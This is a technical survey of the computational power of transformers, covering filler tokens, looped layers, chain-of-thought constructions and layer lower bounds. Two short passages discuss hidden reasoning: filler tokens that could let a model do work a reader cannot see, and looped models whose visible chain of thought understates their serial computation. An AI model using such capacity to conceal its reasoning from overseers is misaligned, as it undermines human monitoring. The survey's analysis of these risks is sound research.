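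The upper bound needed no new argument, because circuits can simulate the longer sequence in the same way as before. For the other direction, Merrill and Sabharwal used a 1990 theorem by Barrington, Immerman and Straubing, which describes uniform TC0 as the set of string properties that can be written in a certain logic. Its formulas can specify which token is at position $i$, compare positions, and combine statements with AND and OR. They can also use the phrases "for some position $i$", "for every position $i$" and "for most pairs of positions $(i,j)$".

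Take the statement that every 1 in a string has a 0 somewhere after it. Written out, it is: for every $i$, for some $j$, either position $i$ does not hold a 1, or $j$ comes after $i$ and holds a 0. The formula has two variables, so the transformer gets $n^2$ filler tokens, one for each pair of values. If the input has 10 tokens, there are 100 filler tokens, and one of them stands for $i = 3$, $j = 7$. The computation runs as follows:

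1. The filler token for (3, 7) attends to positions 3 and 7, retrieves what they hold, and checks the part of the statement after "for some $j$".
2. To evaluate "for some $j$", it attends equally to the ten filler tokens with $i = 3$ and averages their results. The average is above zero exactly when some $j$ works.
3. To evaluate "for every $i$", it attends equally to the ten filler tokens with $j = 7$. The average is 1 exactly when the statement holds for all $i$.

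"For most pairs" works the same way, with a threshold of one half. Each level of nesting in the formula takes one layer, so the number of layers depends on the formula and not on $n$. The weights are also the same for every $n$. Only the number of filler tokens grows with $n$, because a formula with $k$ variables takes $n^k$ of them. With five variables and an input of 1,000 tokens, that would be $10^{15}$ filler tokens.

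### Filler tokens as gates and wires

London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, reached similar results with a more literal construction, which gives every gate and every wire of a circuit its own filler token. Two transformer layers simulate one circuit layer. First, each wire token copies the value at the start of its wire. Then each gate token adds up the values on its incoming wires, and the feedforward step compares the total with the gate's threshold.

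The position vectors contain the circuit's wiring diagram. Both the vectors and the weights may change with $n$, if a machine with logarithmic memory can compute them. This construction is further from practice than Merrill and Sabharwal's, which uses a single set of weights, because nobody designs position vectors around a particular circuit.

With log precision, these transformers recognise exactly log-space-uniform TC0. With constant precision and a width proportional to $\log n$, they recognise exactly AC0. For the AC0 result, London and Kanade assumed that a number too large for the hardware to store stays at the largest value it can store. If the number wraps around instead, the model can count modulo a fixed number, which takes it outside AC0.

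The strict gain in the paper's title holds for constant precision. Circuits of some fixed polynomial size can simulate a transformer without filler, and some AC0 problems provably need larger circuits. This argument works for non-uniform families, in which the model for each $n$ can be arbitrary. For uniform families, London and Kanade needed a fixed number of layers and $2^{(\log n)^c}$ filler tokens, more than any polynomial.

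Nobody has proved that filler tokens add power at log precision, so the gain remains a conjecture. A proof would need a TC0 problem that an ordinary transformer can't solve. Known lower bounds are too weak to show that such a problem exists, because a circuit that simulates attention uses at least $n^2$ wires, and the best general lower bound on wires for TC0 is only slightly above $n$.

Filler tokens cannot replace layers, however. London and Kanade show that, at constant precision, for every number of layers there is a larger number with which transformers can solve more problems, even when both the shallower and deeper models get any polynomial amount of filler. The result follows from Johan Håstad's 1986 theorem on the depth of AC0 circuits and needs no unproven conjecture, which is rare for a comparison of two constant depths. It does not establish that a model with 120 layers can solve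 more problems than one with 60.

A model could in principle use meaningless tokens to do work that a human reader can't see. London and Kanade consider this risk of hidden reasoning limited, because filler helps only with problems that break up into parallel pieces, while the reasoning in training data mostly proceeds step by step. Their argument is reassuring for tasks like the A5 word problem, which filler doesn't make solvable if TC0 ≠ NC1, but less so for a search through many independent candidates, which is the kind of work that filler suits best.

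### Precision and depth matter, extra width does not

In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) studied how much such results depend on the model's depth, precision, width and uniformity when it has polynomially many filler tokens. Their results use the classes AC$^d$ and TC$^d$, which have the same gates and size limits as AC0 and TC0 but allow circuit depth proportional to $(\log n)^d$.

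| Layers | Precision | Width | Languages recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | From $\log n$ to any polynomial | Log-space-uniform AC0 |
| Constant | From $\log n$ to any polynomial | From constant to any polynomial | Log-space-uniform TC0 |
| $(\log n)^d$ | Constant | From $\log n$ to any polynomial | DLOGTIME-uniform AC$^d$ |
| $(\log n)^d$ | From $\log n$ to any polynomial | From constant to any polynomial | DLOGTIME-uniform TC$^d$ |

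The table assumes that a machine with logarithmic memory can compute the model's weights for each $n$. If the same weights must work for every $n$, Merrill and Sabharwal's result changes the second row to DLOGTIME-uniform TC0 and leaves the last row unchanged. The last row stays the same because a model with at least $\log n$ rounds of computation can itself compute anything that a machine with logarithmic memory could have supplied.

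The one condition on size is that width times precision must be at least of order $\log n$ bits, because the model has to distinguish $n$ positions. Real models have far more. At 16 bits per value, the largest GPT-3 model stores almost 200,000 bits for each token, while 20 bits are enough to distinguish a million positions.

Extra width beyond that minimum never moves a model to a different row, and neither does precision beyond $\log n$. Going from constant to logarithmic precision does, and no polynomial width can compensate for constant precision. This difference is proven at constant depth. Only the activations, the values the model computes during the pass, need the extra bits. Developers often compress the weights to a few bits and keep the activations more precise. According to London and Kanade, this leaves the class at TC0 as long as the feedforward step can still apply exact thresholds.

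The claim that size doesn't change a transformer's computational class holds for extra width at fixed depth, if the model has enough filler tokens. Without filler, width can matter, as Li and colleagues' result on polynomially wide transformers suggests. Width and filler both provide the same parallel workspace, but only widening the model requires new weights.

Softmax and average-hard attention give the same classes in the table, but the softmax has to become more sharply peaked as $n$ grows. It is unclear whether a softmax model with a single set of weights could match the average-hard one. The arithmetic may be a bigger gap between theory and practice. Svete and colleagues assume fixed-point numbers and use the rounding in their proofs. They warn that the results, particularly the upper bounds, may not carry over to floating-point numbers, which most real models use.

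### Repeating a block of layers

A looped transformer has initial layers, a block of layers that it applies repeatedly, and final layers. The number of repetitions can grow with $n$.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers with polynomially many filler tokens and $(\log n)^d$ layer repetitions, where $n$ is the input length, recognise exactly the languages in TC$^d$. The union of these classes over all $d$ is NC. For an input of a million tokens, $\log n$ is about 20, $(\log n)^2$ about 400 and $(\log n)^3$ about 8,000.

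One direction is simple. A circuit of constant depth can simulate the block, so $(\log n)^d$ copies of it in sequence simulate the whole model. The other direction uses reductions, which translate one problem into another, and it builds up the transformer's abilities in stages:

1. With filler, a fixed-depth transformer can compute everything in uniform TC0, so it can carry out any translation that needs only a very simple circuit.
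2. With $\log n$ repetitions, it can also solve graph connectivity with one-way edges. This problem is complete for NL, so the transformer can solve all of NL.
3. NL includes everything that a machine with logarithmic memory can compute. The transformer can therefore carry out any translation that such a machine can.
4. Such a machine can translate every problem in TC$^d$ into the evaluation of a given circuit of depth $(\log n)^d$. In each repetition, the transformer evaluates all gates whose inputs are ready.

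TC$^1$, the class reached with $\log n$ repetitions, contains the A5 word problem, graph connectivity and the evaluation of logical formulas. Researchers do not expect a fixed number of layers to solve any of these for all $n$, and adding a chain of thought of only $\log n$ tokens would not help. TC$^1$ also contains all context-free languages, which can describe the nested syntax of most programming languages.

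However, the number of filler tokens can make a construction impractical. *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) shows that a transformer can recognize any context-free language by repeating layers about $\log n$ times and using on the order of $n^6$ filler tokens, where $n$ is the length of the string. For a string of 100 tokens, that is about $10^{12}$ filler tokens. If the grammar allows only one way to parse each string, on the order of $n^3$ are enough, or about a million.

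Constant precision weakens a looped model less than an ordinary one. By the table, $\log n$ repetitions at constant precision give AC$^1$, which contains NL and therefore both the A5 word problem and connectivity. In general, TC$^d$ lies inside AC$^{d+1}$, so multiplying the number of repetitions by $\log n$ makes up for the lower precision. The position vectors then have to supply facts such as quotients and remainders, which the model cannot compute at constant precision.

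The gain comes from depth and doesn't require reusing the weights. Svete and colleagues point out that their results also hold for a stack of $(\log n)^d$ different layers, provided that a machine with logarithmic memory can generate all the weights. Looping adds depth without storing more parameters.

Unless NC equals P, $(\log n)^d$ repetitions are still not enough to evaluate an arbitrary circuit, however large the constant $d$ is. This problem is complete for P, and the circuit's depth can be nearly as large as its number of gates. A model can compute more with more repetitions. The survey *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes a construction by Saunshi and colleagues that reproduces $m$ steps of chain of thought with $m$ repetitions and $m$ filler tokens, if the model always picks its most likely token. The construction also needs wider vectors and a few more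 layers and attention heads. When $m$ is as large as $n$, the model loses most of its speed advantage, because the repetitions have to run one after another.

### Regular languages as a tree of products

Merrill and Sabharwal's other 2025 paper, *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, works out two cases layer by layer, so readers can count the layers for particular inputs.

The first case is regular languages. A finite automaton has a fixed set of states, and each token it reads moves it from one state to another. Each token therefore defines a function from states to states, and the whole string applies these functions in order. As with the A5 permutations, one can combine neighbouring functions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on up a tree.

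The transformer keeps track of the tree by marking some tokens as active. At first, all tokens are active, and each holds its own function. In every round, each active token retrieves the previous active token's product and combines it with its own using a lookup table in the feedforward step. Then every other active token becomes inactive. In a string of eight tokens, tokens 2, 4, 6 and 8 are still active after one round, and each holds the product of two functions. After the second round, tokens 4 and 8 each hold the product of four, and after the third, token 8 holds the product of the whole string.

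If the length is not a power of two, some products would be lost without an extra token at the end of the string to collect them. With six tokens, for example, token 6 drops out in the second round, when it holds only the product of tokens 5 and 6. The extra token picks up this product. In the next round, token 4 drops out, and the extra token puts the product of tokens 1 to 4 in front of the product it already holds.

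Most of the layers go into deciding which tokens drop out. In a looped model the block is identical in every round, so it can't contain a schedule. Instead, each token counts the active tokens up to its own position and remains active if the count is even. Attention can do the counting, but finding the remainder takes a division routine of seven layers. The block has eight layers in all, since the multiplication runs alongside, and the full model has

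$$8\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 9$$

layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. If the layers may differ from one another, each can have its round number built in, and the check takes only one layer. The total falls to

$$4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5 .$$

Liu and colleagues published a tree construction in 2023, but it needed different weights for each $n$, unusual position vectors and a transformer that doesn't add each layer's result to the existing vector. Merrill and Sabharwal's looped version uses one standard set of weights for every $n$.

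The tree works for any operation where the grouping doesn't matter. If $b$ layers can combine two items, about $b \log n$ layers can combine $n$ of them. Merrill and Sabharwal could not say whether a transformer without filler can multiply even two matrices of whole numbers. With polynomially many filler tokens, $\log n$ repetitions of the layers are enough to multiply $n$ such matrices, because that problem is in TC$^1$.

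### Connectivity by doubling paths

The second case is graph connectivity between two points, $s$ and $t$. The input starts with the graph, written as a table of $n^2$ tokens with a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if an edge goes from $i$ to $j$. The next $n^3$ tokens are filler, followed by $s$ and $t$.

The construction computes two kinds of statements. $B_\ell(i,j)$ means that a path of at most $2^\ell$ edges leads from $i$ to $j$. $C_\ell(i,k,j)$ means that such a path exists with $k$ as a halfway point, so that each half has at most $2^{\ell-1}$ edges. They follow from one another:

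$$B_0(i,j) \iff \text{there is an edge from } i \text{ to } j, \text{ or } i = j$$
$$C_{\ell+1}(i,k,j) \iff B_\ell(i,k) \text{ and } B_\ell(k,j)$$
$$B_{\ell+1}(i,j) \iff C_{\ell+1}(i,k,j) \text{ for some } k$$

Suppose the graph is a chain of five points, with edges from 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 to 5. In the first round, $C_1(1,2,3)$ and $C_1(3,4,5)$ are true, which gives $B_1(1,3)$ and $B_1(3,5)$. In the second round, these give $C_2(1,3,5)$ and therefore $B_2(1,5)$, so the path of four edges from 1 to 5 is found in two rounds.

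Each input token stores one $B$ statement and each filler token one $C$ statement, so a round takes only two layers. In the first, the filler token for $(i,k,j)$ attends to the input tokens for $(i,k)$ and $(k,j)$. In the second, the input token for $(i,j)$ attends equally to the $n$ filler tokens that have $i$ and $j$ as end points, and checks whether any of them holds a true statement. Before the rounds begin, 17 layers let each token work out which points it stands for and set up $B_0$. One last layer reads off the answer for $s$ and $t$, for a total of

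$$18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil .$$

### What a fixed number of layers can handle

Each formula also gives the largest input that a model with a given number of layers can handle. In the table below, "different layers" and "repeated block" are the two versions of the construction for regular languages.

| Layers | Longest string, different layers | Longest string, repeated block | Largest graph | Filler tokens for that graph |
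|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64 tokens | 4 tokens | 128 points | 2.1 million |
| 80 | 262,144 tokens | 256 tokens | 2.1 billion points | About $10^{28}$ |

The unrounded figures in the paper's introduction, 107 and 440,000 tokens, each require one more layer than the introduction allows. A string of 107 tokens needs seven rounds and therefore 33 layers, and one of 440,000 needs 19 rounds and 81 layers. The discrepancy hardly affects the paper's main point, that four more layers double the length.

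The figure for graphs is more misleading, because the context window limits the size of the graph long before the number of layers does. Merrill and Sabharwal call the limits at 80 layers "practically unbounded" and give 2.1 billion points for connectivity. Eighty layers are enough for that many points, but the construction also needs $n^3$ filler tokens, or about $10^{28}$, and the table of edges alone would take more than $10^{18}$ tokens. A window of 256,000 tokens can hold the input and filler for at most 63 points, and a graph of that size needs only 30 layers.

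Even a limit of 63 points is too high for a model that generates text, because the input tokens have to read filler tokens that come after them, which such a model does not allow. Merrill and Sabharwal show how to get around this by laying out roughly one copy of the whole sequence per layer, which would lower the limit to about 20 points.

All these figures are sufficient amounts, and other constructions may need less. Svete and colleagues note that the existing constructions do not establish the minimum amount of filler for a given problem. For products in a finite group such as A5, Le and colleagues report a much shallower construction by Saunshi and colleagues. It needs only one layer, repeated $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ times, if the width may grow in proportion to $\log n$. By their formulas, 18 repetitions are enough to multiply 262,144 permutations from A5. The layer uses 75 values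 per token and a feedforward step 3,636 values wide, which is narrow by the standards of current language models. Merrill and Sabharwal's version needs 77 layers for the same length.

With 32 repetitions, the shallower construction would cover about 4 billion permutations, far more than any current context window holds. So if a 32-layer model fails at the A5 word problem on a few hundred permutations, the TC0 bound is not the reason. More likely, training did not find such a solution. The models that Merrill and Sabharwal trained on A5 needed about 4.8 layers, rather than one, for each doubling of the length.

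## Constructions that show what chain of thought adds

A transformer of fixed size can solve problems that are probably outside TC0 if it writes a long enough chain of thought. Theorists prove this by picking an algorithm and specifying weights that make the model carry it out in its generated text, usually with one token for each step.

### Running products as tokens

For the A5 word problem, each reasoning token is a running product. Given the sequence $a, b, a, c$ from the table of five lines, the model reads the four permutations and then writes one token for each row of that table. If each token lists the current positions of lines 1 to 5, the chain of thought is 12345, 23145, 24153, 34251, 43152. The model then answers no, because the last arrangement differs from the first.

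Each new token depends only on the product the model has just written and the next permutation in the input. That permutation is always $n$ places back, so attention can retrieve it. The feedforward step then looks up the new product in a table with $60 \times 60 = 3{,}600$ entries.

A few layers are enough for this, however long the sequence is. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, point out that a result written as a token is fed back into the first layer on the next forward pass, so the number of layers no longer limits how many steps can depend on one another. With 1,000 permutations, the computation goes through the layers about 1,000 times. A circuit that simulated these passes in sequence would get deeper as $n$ grows, so the proof of the TC0 bound no longer works.

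The same method works for any finite automaton, using tokens that represent its current state. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) uses it to show that about $n$ reasoning tokens are enough to recognise any regular language.

### The layer-norm hash

The hard part is retrieving a token from the exact position. A model of constant width has to work out positions by averaging. If an attention head gives equal weight to $i$ tokens, and the first has the value 1 and the rest have 0, the result is $1/i$. Other counts also come out divided by $i$, so the number 5 is stored as 5/9 at position 9 and as 5/20 at position 20, and the model can't compare the two directly.

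Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from a vector and divides it by its length. They apply it to four numbers:

$$\phi(x, y) = \frac{(x,\; y,\; -x,\; -y)}{\sqrt{2x^2 + 2y^2}}$$

The mean is already zero, and dividing by the length cancels any common factor. Therefore $\phi(5/9, 1/9)$ and $\phi(5/20, 1/20)$ are both equal to $\phi(5, 1)$. When a query holds the number $q$ and a key holds the number $k$, the attention score is

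$$\phi(q,1) \cdot \phi(k,1) = \frac{qk+1}{\sqrt{(q^2+1)(k^2+1)}} ,$$

which equals 1 if $q = k$ and is smaller otherwise. It is the cosine of the angle between the directions $(q,1)$ and $(k,1)$. A query for 3 scores 0.990 against 2, exactly 1 against 3, and 0.997 against 4, so hard attention picks the 3.

The score of a near miss gets closer to 1 as the numbers grow. For the neighbours $i-1$ and $i$, the guaranteed gap from 1 is only $1/(2i^4)$. A number of bits proportional to $\log i$ can still represent such a gap, so the proof works at log precision. However, the formula gives a score for 64 against 65 that already rounds to 1 in 32-bit floating point. Brösamle and Eckstein also warn in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) that rounding to 32 bits can break similar constructions at small context lengths.

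### Simulating a Turing machine

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a finite set of states and one or more tapes, which are rows of cells that each hold a symbol. Each tape has a pointer to one cell. (Computer scientists call the pointer a head, but it is unrelated to attention heads.) At each step the machine reads the symbols under its pointers. A fixed table, the transition rule, then gives the next state, the symbols to write and the direction in which each pointer moves.

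A tape can have far more cells than a vector of constant width can store. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore store only the changes. Each reasoning token records one machine step, that is, the new state, the symbols written and the moves. There are finitely many such combinations, so the vocabulary is finite. To produce the next token, the model does the following:

1. It finds each pointer's position by averaging all the past moves, with a move to the right as +1 and a move to the left as −1. The result is the position divided by the number of tokens so far, a form that the hash can handle.
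2. It uses the hash to find the most recent step at which the pointer was in the same cell, and retrieves the symbol that the machine wrote there. On the input tape, it looks up the input token at that position instead.
3. The feedforward step applies the transition rule to the state and the retrieved symbols, which gives the next token.

Suppose a machine with one work tape has taken five steps.

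| Step | Pointer's cell | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | Right |
| 2 | 1 | B | Right |
| 3 | 2 | C | Left |
| 4 | 1 | D | Left |
| 5 | 0 | E | Right |

The moves add up to $1+1-1-1+1 = 1$, so the pointer is now at cell 1. It was there at steps 2 and 4. The machine wrote D at the later of the two, so the cell contains D.

Steps 2 and 4 match equally well, so to make the model prefer the later one, Merrill and Sabharwal subtract a small penalty from each score that shrinks for later tokens. The penalty for token $j$ has to be below $1/(2j^4)$, or an earlier exact match could score lower than a later near match. They build the penalty from differences between $1/j$, $1/(j-1)$, $1/(j-2)$ and $1/(j-3)$, which one layer can compute. The model must also detect when the pointer reaches a cell for the first time. To do this, it retrieves the position along with the symbol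 and treats the cell as blank if the position is wrong.

A computation of $t$ steps therefore takes $t$ reasoning tokens, plus one token for each output symbol. The depth, width and weights stay the same for every input length, while the precision grows logarithmically with the total number of tokens. The proof assumes average-hard attention in which no position attends to itself, and it lets each layer normalise a chosen part of the vector. Pérez and colleagues published a similar simulation in 2021, but theirs used a separate encoder for the input, unusual attention scores and position vectors that contain the unbounded number $i$.

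### From log n tokens to unlimited tokens

What a transformer can compute depends on how fast the chain of thought grows with the input length $n$.

| Reasoning tokens | Problems solved | Attention | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of $\log n$ | None outside AC0 | Softmax | Constant |
| Order of $\log n$ | None outside TC0 | Softmax | $\log n$ |
| Order of $n$ | All regular languages, and all problems that a Turing machine solves in linear time; none that take much longer than $n^2$ | Average-hard | $\log n$ |
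| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly P | Average-hard | $\log n$ |
| Unlimited | Everything a Turing machine can solve | Average-hard, or softmax with relative position encodings | Grows with the chain |

The first two rows follow from an argument by Li and colleagues. A chain of $\log n$ tokens is so short that a circuit can try every chain in parallel. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about $n^{16.6}$ chains of $\log_2 n$ tokens, which is polynomial in $n$. For each chain, the circuit checks whether every token is the one the model would write after the tokens before it. Only the chain the model would actually write passes, and the circuit outputs that chain's answer. The checks run in parallel, so the circuit's depth stays constant. Merrill and Sabharwal had earlier proved only that models with chains this short can solve only problems in L, and they knew of no concrete reasoning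 problem for which $\log n$ tokens would help.

With order $n$ tokens, the Turing machine simulation gives the lower bound. The upper bound comes from counting operations. The model runs at most about $n + t$ forward passes, and each pass compares the current token with at most $n + t$ others, so an ordinary computer can simulate it in about $(n+t)^2$ steps, up to logarithmic factors. The computer could also store only the $t$ generated tokens and recompute everything else, which takes memory proportional to $t + \log n$.

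Because of the time bound, transformers with linear chains of thought cannot recognise every context-free language unless there is a parsing algorithm that takes roughly $n^2$ steps. It is not known whether such an algorithm exists. The best known algorithms take about as long as multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices, and the known lower bounds are below $n^2$.

With polynomially many tokens, the two bounds match, and the model can solve exactly the problems in P. Any problem in P has a Turing machine that solves it in at most $n^c$ steps for some constant $c$, and the model can simulate those steps in $n^c$ tokens. Conversely, polynomially many forward passes take polynomial time, so any problem the model solves this way is in P. This was the first exact match between a class of transformers and a standard complexity class. P includes problems that a single forward pass probably can't solve,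 such as solving systems of linear equations.

This matters for the claim that a model's size doesn't change its computational class. A fixed model goes from TC0 to P by writing a longer chain of thought, without any new parameters. One set of weights is enough for all of P if it simulates a universal Turing machine, which reads another machine's transition rule as part of its input, so the prompt serves as a program.

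The last row needs a slightly different definition. As Kolaitis and Sengupta note, the number of tokens is no longer fixed in advance, so the model has to accept by writing a special token. Such a model is Turing-complete, meaning it can carry out any computation a computer program can. It also has to be able to read an unlimited amount of text, or to discard some of it without losing what it needs.

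### One token per gate

Li and colleagues use circuits instead of Turing machines. They show that a transformer with constant depth, constant precision and a width proportional to $\log n$ can simulate any circuit of $T$ gates by writing $T$ tokens, for any polynomial $T$.

The model writes the value of each gate as a token, in an order that puts each gate after its inputs. For example, to compute (NOT $x_1$) AND $x_2$ for $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, it first writes 1 for the NOT gate and then 1 for the AND gate, which is the answer. The vector for each position contains the type of the next gate and the indices of its two inputs. Attention fetches the values of those inputs, and the feedforward step combines them. A deep circuit, in which every gate depends on the previous one, takes no more tokens than a shallow circuit with the same number of gates.

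Here the position vectors encode the program, and they can be completely different for each $n$. With polynomially many tokens, the models therefore recognise exactly P/poly, the non-uniform version of P. Merrill and Sabharwal's result is closer to practice in that one set of weights works for all $n$, while Li and colleagues' result is closer in its treatment of precision. At constant precision, a single forward pass cannot even compute parity for all $n$, but a long enough chain of thought completely removes this limitation.

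The same paper shows that with polynomial width and logarithmic precision, each token can stand for the result of a whole TC0 computation instead of a single gate. With $n^k$ tokens, for any fixed $k$, models of polynomial width solve strictly more problems than models with a width of order $\log n$, and the proof doesn't rely on any unproven conjecture. Both kinds of model solve the same class of problems once the chain can have any polynomial length, though the wider model may need a shorter chain.

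The construction also suggests why the content of the tokens matters. In a 2022 experiment by Wei and colleagues, a model that wrote only dots before its answer did no better than one that answered directly. Like other filler tokens, dots add parallel workspace but don't carry a result back to the first layer.

### Softmax attention

Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation relies on hard attention to pick out a single token. With softmax, the two highest-scoring tokens get nearly equal weights when their scores are close. Multiplying the scores by a large factor could separate the weights, but the factor would have to grow with the length of the text.

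*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by simulating a different machine, called a counter machine. It stores a few whole numbers, called counters, and its instructions can add a constant to a counter or test whether it is zero. Counter machines can compute everything that Turing machines can, though much more slowly. They suit softmax because attention with equal weights is good at counting. Each reasoning token names the instruction the machine just carried out. To find a counter's current value, the model counts how often each instruction appears in the text and adds up the effects.

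For example, a machine can check whether a string contains an even number of $a$'s by repeatedly subtracting 2. If there are four, the model writes the "subtract 2" token twice. At that point the number of $a$'s minus twice the number of these tokens is zero, so the model writes the accepting token. If there are five, the value eventually goes from 1 to −1. No rule applies to a negative value, so the model stops without accepting.

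Counts do not preserve the order of the letters, and Jiang and colleagues prove that their model without position information cannot recognise palindromes, even with unlimited tokens. They fix this by adding relative position encodings, which adjust attention scores according to the positions of the two tokens. The model then writes blank tokens until the length of the text, in binary, encodes the input. For an input of 20 letters from a two-letter alphabet, the text must exceed two million tokens before the simulation begins. Brösamle and Eckstein list the total number of tokens as exponential in the Turing machine's running time. So the result establishes what softmax transformers can compute in principle, but it doesn't show that they can solve every problem in P with polynomially many tokens.

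Brösamle and Eckstein's own construction is much faster, using a number of tokens proportional to the running time plus the input length. They store positions in binary, spread over many entries that are each −1, 0 or 1. A single wrong bit then changes the attention score by a fixed amount, whereas the hash leaves a gap that shrinks toward zero. They estimate that the 16-bit format bfloat16 is precise enough for contexts of up to about $10^{38}$ tokens. Developers have to choose a maximum running time in advance, because the model's depth and width both grow as the logarithm of that maximum. The number of parameters grows as the cube of the logarithm, so raising the maximum from a thousand steps to a million multiplies the number of parameters by about eight. This growth is mild, and real models have more than enough depth and width for it.

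### What the tokens cost

Chain of thought gives up the parallelism that makes transformers fast. In theory, an 80-layer model could multiply 262,144 permutations from A5 in a single forward pass, using the tree of products. If the same model writes out the running products instead, it needs one pass per permutation, which means running about 21 million layers in sequence. Writing out the running products takes only a few layers per token, but a model that shallow would still need more than 262,000 sequential passes.

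For other problems, a construction can use far more tokens than necessary. Merrill and Sabharwal show that order $n^2$ tokens are enough to decide graph connectivity with one-way edges, where $n$ is the input length, by simulating a search that goes from point to point. A graph of 30 points has an edge table with 900 entries, so the simulation would take on the order of 810,000 tokens. Much of that length comes from simulating a Turing machine, whose pointer has to move one cell at a time, whereas attention can jump to any position. Such constructions give upper limits on the chain length a task requires, and shorter chains may well exist.

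Repeating layers adds depth more efficiently than writing out reasoning tokens. According to *To CoT or To Loop?* (2025), $\log n$ repetitions can solve graph connectivity, while $\log n$ reasoning tokens leave the model in TC0. For the 30-point graph, Merrill and Sabharwal's looped construction needs only five repetitions of two layers, although it also uses 27,000 filler tokens. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning in the hidden vectors allows more efficient parallel computation than written reasoning.

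The difference comes from how much information each step passes on. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 17 bits. Each repetition of a looped model's layers passes on the vectors at every position. For 1,000 tokens in a model as wide as the largest GPT-3, that is about 200 million bits. A circuit can therefore try every possible short chain of thought, but a looped model's vectors have too many possible values for it to do the same.

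*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi et al., 2025) shows that loops can also do everything that an equal number of reasoning tokens can. Its construction uses a counter to track the repetitions. In each repetition, the feedforward step works out which token the original model would have generated next and puts that token's vector in the next blank filler position. With $\log n$ steps, reasoning tokens cannot do everything that loops can unless TC0 equals NL. With polynomially many steps, both methods can solve every problem in P and differ only in speed.

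A model can also combine looping with chain of thought. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) constructs a model that repeats its layers $L$ times for every token and carries out one step of a simulated machine in each repetition. This shortens both the chain and the context window it requires by a factor of $L$. With $L = 10$, a chain of 10,000 tokens shrinks to 1,000, and the text shows only every tenth step. The model still performs 10,000 sequential steps, so a looped model can do much more serial computation than the length of its visible chain of thought suggests. The proof assumes that the input is already suitably arranged in the model's memory and does not count the computation needed to put it there.

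Running many short chains in parallel does not replace a long one. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) study the task of deciding which of two points in a graph is connected to a third, given that exactly one is. A single chain of polynomial length solves this task, but a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does no better than guessing as the graphs grow, unless TC0 contains L. This is because a circuit can run all the short chains side by side and count the votes with majority gates, so the whole procedure stays in TC0.

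All of these constructions show that suitable weights exist, but Merrill and Sabharwal caution that training may not find them. The proofs also assume that every token is correct. If a model got each step right 99.9% of the time and never corrected its mistakes, it would complete a chain of 1,000 steps without an error only 37% of the time. Written reasoning may still be easier to learn than loops, because training text can show each intermediate step. Zhou and Lu conjecture that steps inside a loop are hard to learn because next-token training gives no direct feedback on them.

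## Lower bounds on the layers and reasoning tokens a task needs

To name the birthplace of a book's author, a model has to find the author and then look up where they were born. If the prompt lists the authors of many books and the birthplaces of many authors, two layers of attention are enough, one for each lookup. One layer of fixed width fails once the lists are long enough. The proof counts the bits that attention can carry from one part of the prompt to another, and it doesn't rely on any conjecture about complexity classes.

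### One layer cannot do two lookups

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved this with a game for three players. Grace knows who wrote each book, Faye knows where each author was born, and Xavier has to say where a particular book's author was born. All three know which book. Faye and Grace can send messages to Xavier but not to each other.

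Grace only has to send the author's name. Faye doesn't know which author matters, so her message has to give every author's birthplace. With $n$ authors and $n$ birthplaces, there are $n^n$ possible lists, and specifying one takes $n \log n$ bits. If Faye sends fewer bits, two lists produce the same message. These lists differ on at least one author's birthplace, and when the question leads to that author, Xavier gets the answer wrong for one of the lists.

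An attention layer can do no better than these players. The new vector at the question's position is a weighted sum of values divided by a sum of weights, and both sums split into a part from each player's tokens. Faye's part consists of $d$ values and one total weight for each of the $H$ heads, at $p$ bits each. (Here $d$ is the number of values per head.) The layer therefore fails on some questions whenever

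$$H(d+1)p < n \log n .$$

The largest GPT-3 model has 96 heads with 128 values each. At 16 bits per value, one such layer can pass on 198,144 bits, so the bound applies when there are about 14,350 authors or more. Peng and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the error rate, which implies that this layer would get at least 29% of the answers wrong with 100,000 authors and random lists.

The paper presents the theorem as a possible root cause of hallucinations. Its example is a model that gave the wrong birth date for Frédéric Chopin's father, although the prompt contained both facts needed to answer. This explanation goes too far, because a second layer removes the obstacle and real models have dozens of layers. Their failures on short prompts like this one have another cause.

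### One more layer or polynomially more width

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended the argument to any constant number of layers. This was the first lower bound for multi-layer text-generating transformers that didn't rely on a conjecture. Their task is a longer series of lookups. The prompt contains $L$ tables $z_1, \dots, z_L$, a starting value $i_0$ and a question $w = (w_1, \dots, w_{L-1})$, and the model must compute $i_L$ from

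$$i_1 = z_1(i_0), \qquad i_{\ell+1} = z_{\ell+1}(w_\ell, i_\ell).$$

The tables come in reverse order, so the one needed last comes first. It is also by far the longest. The question comes at the end, and every lookup after the first depends on it, so positions before the question can't work out partial results.

A model with $L+1$ layers solves the task easily, because the last position can do one lookup per layer. This takes a constant number of heads and vectors whose size grows only as a power of $\log n$. With $L$ layers, the model fails whenever

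$$Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}} .$$

Removing a single layer therefore raises the required size from a power of $\log n$ to a power of $n$.

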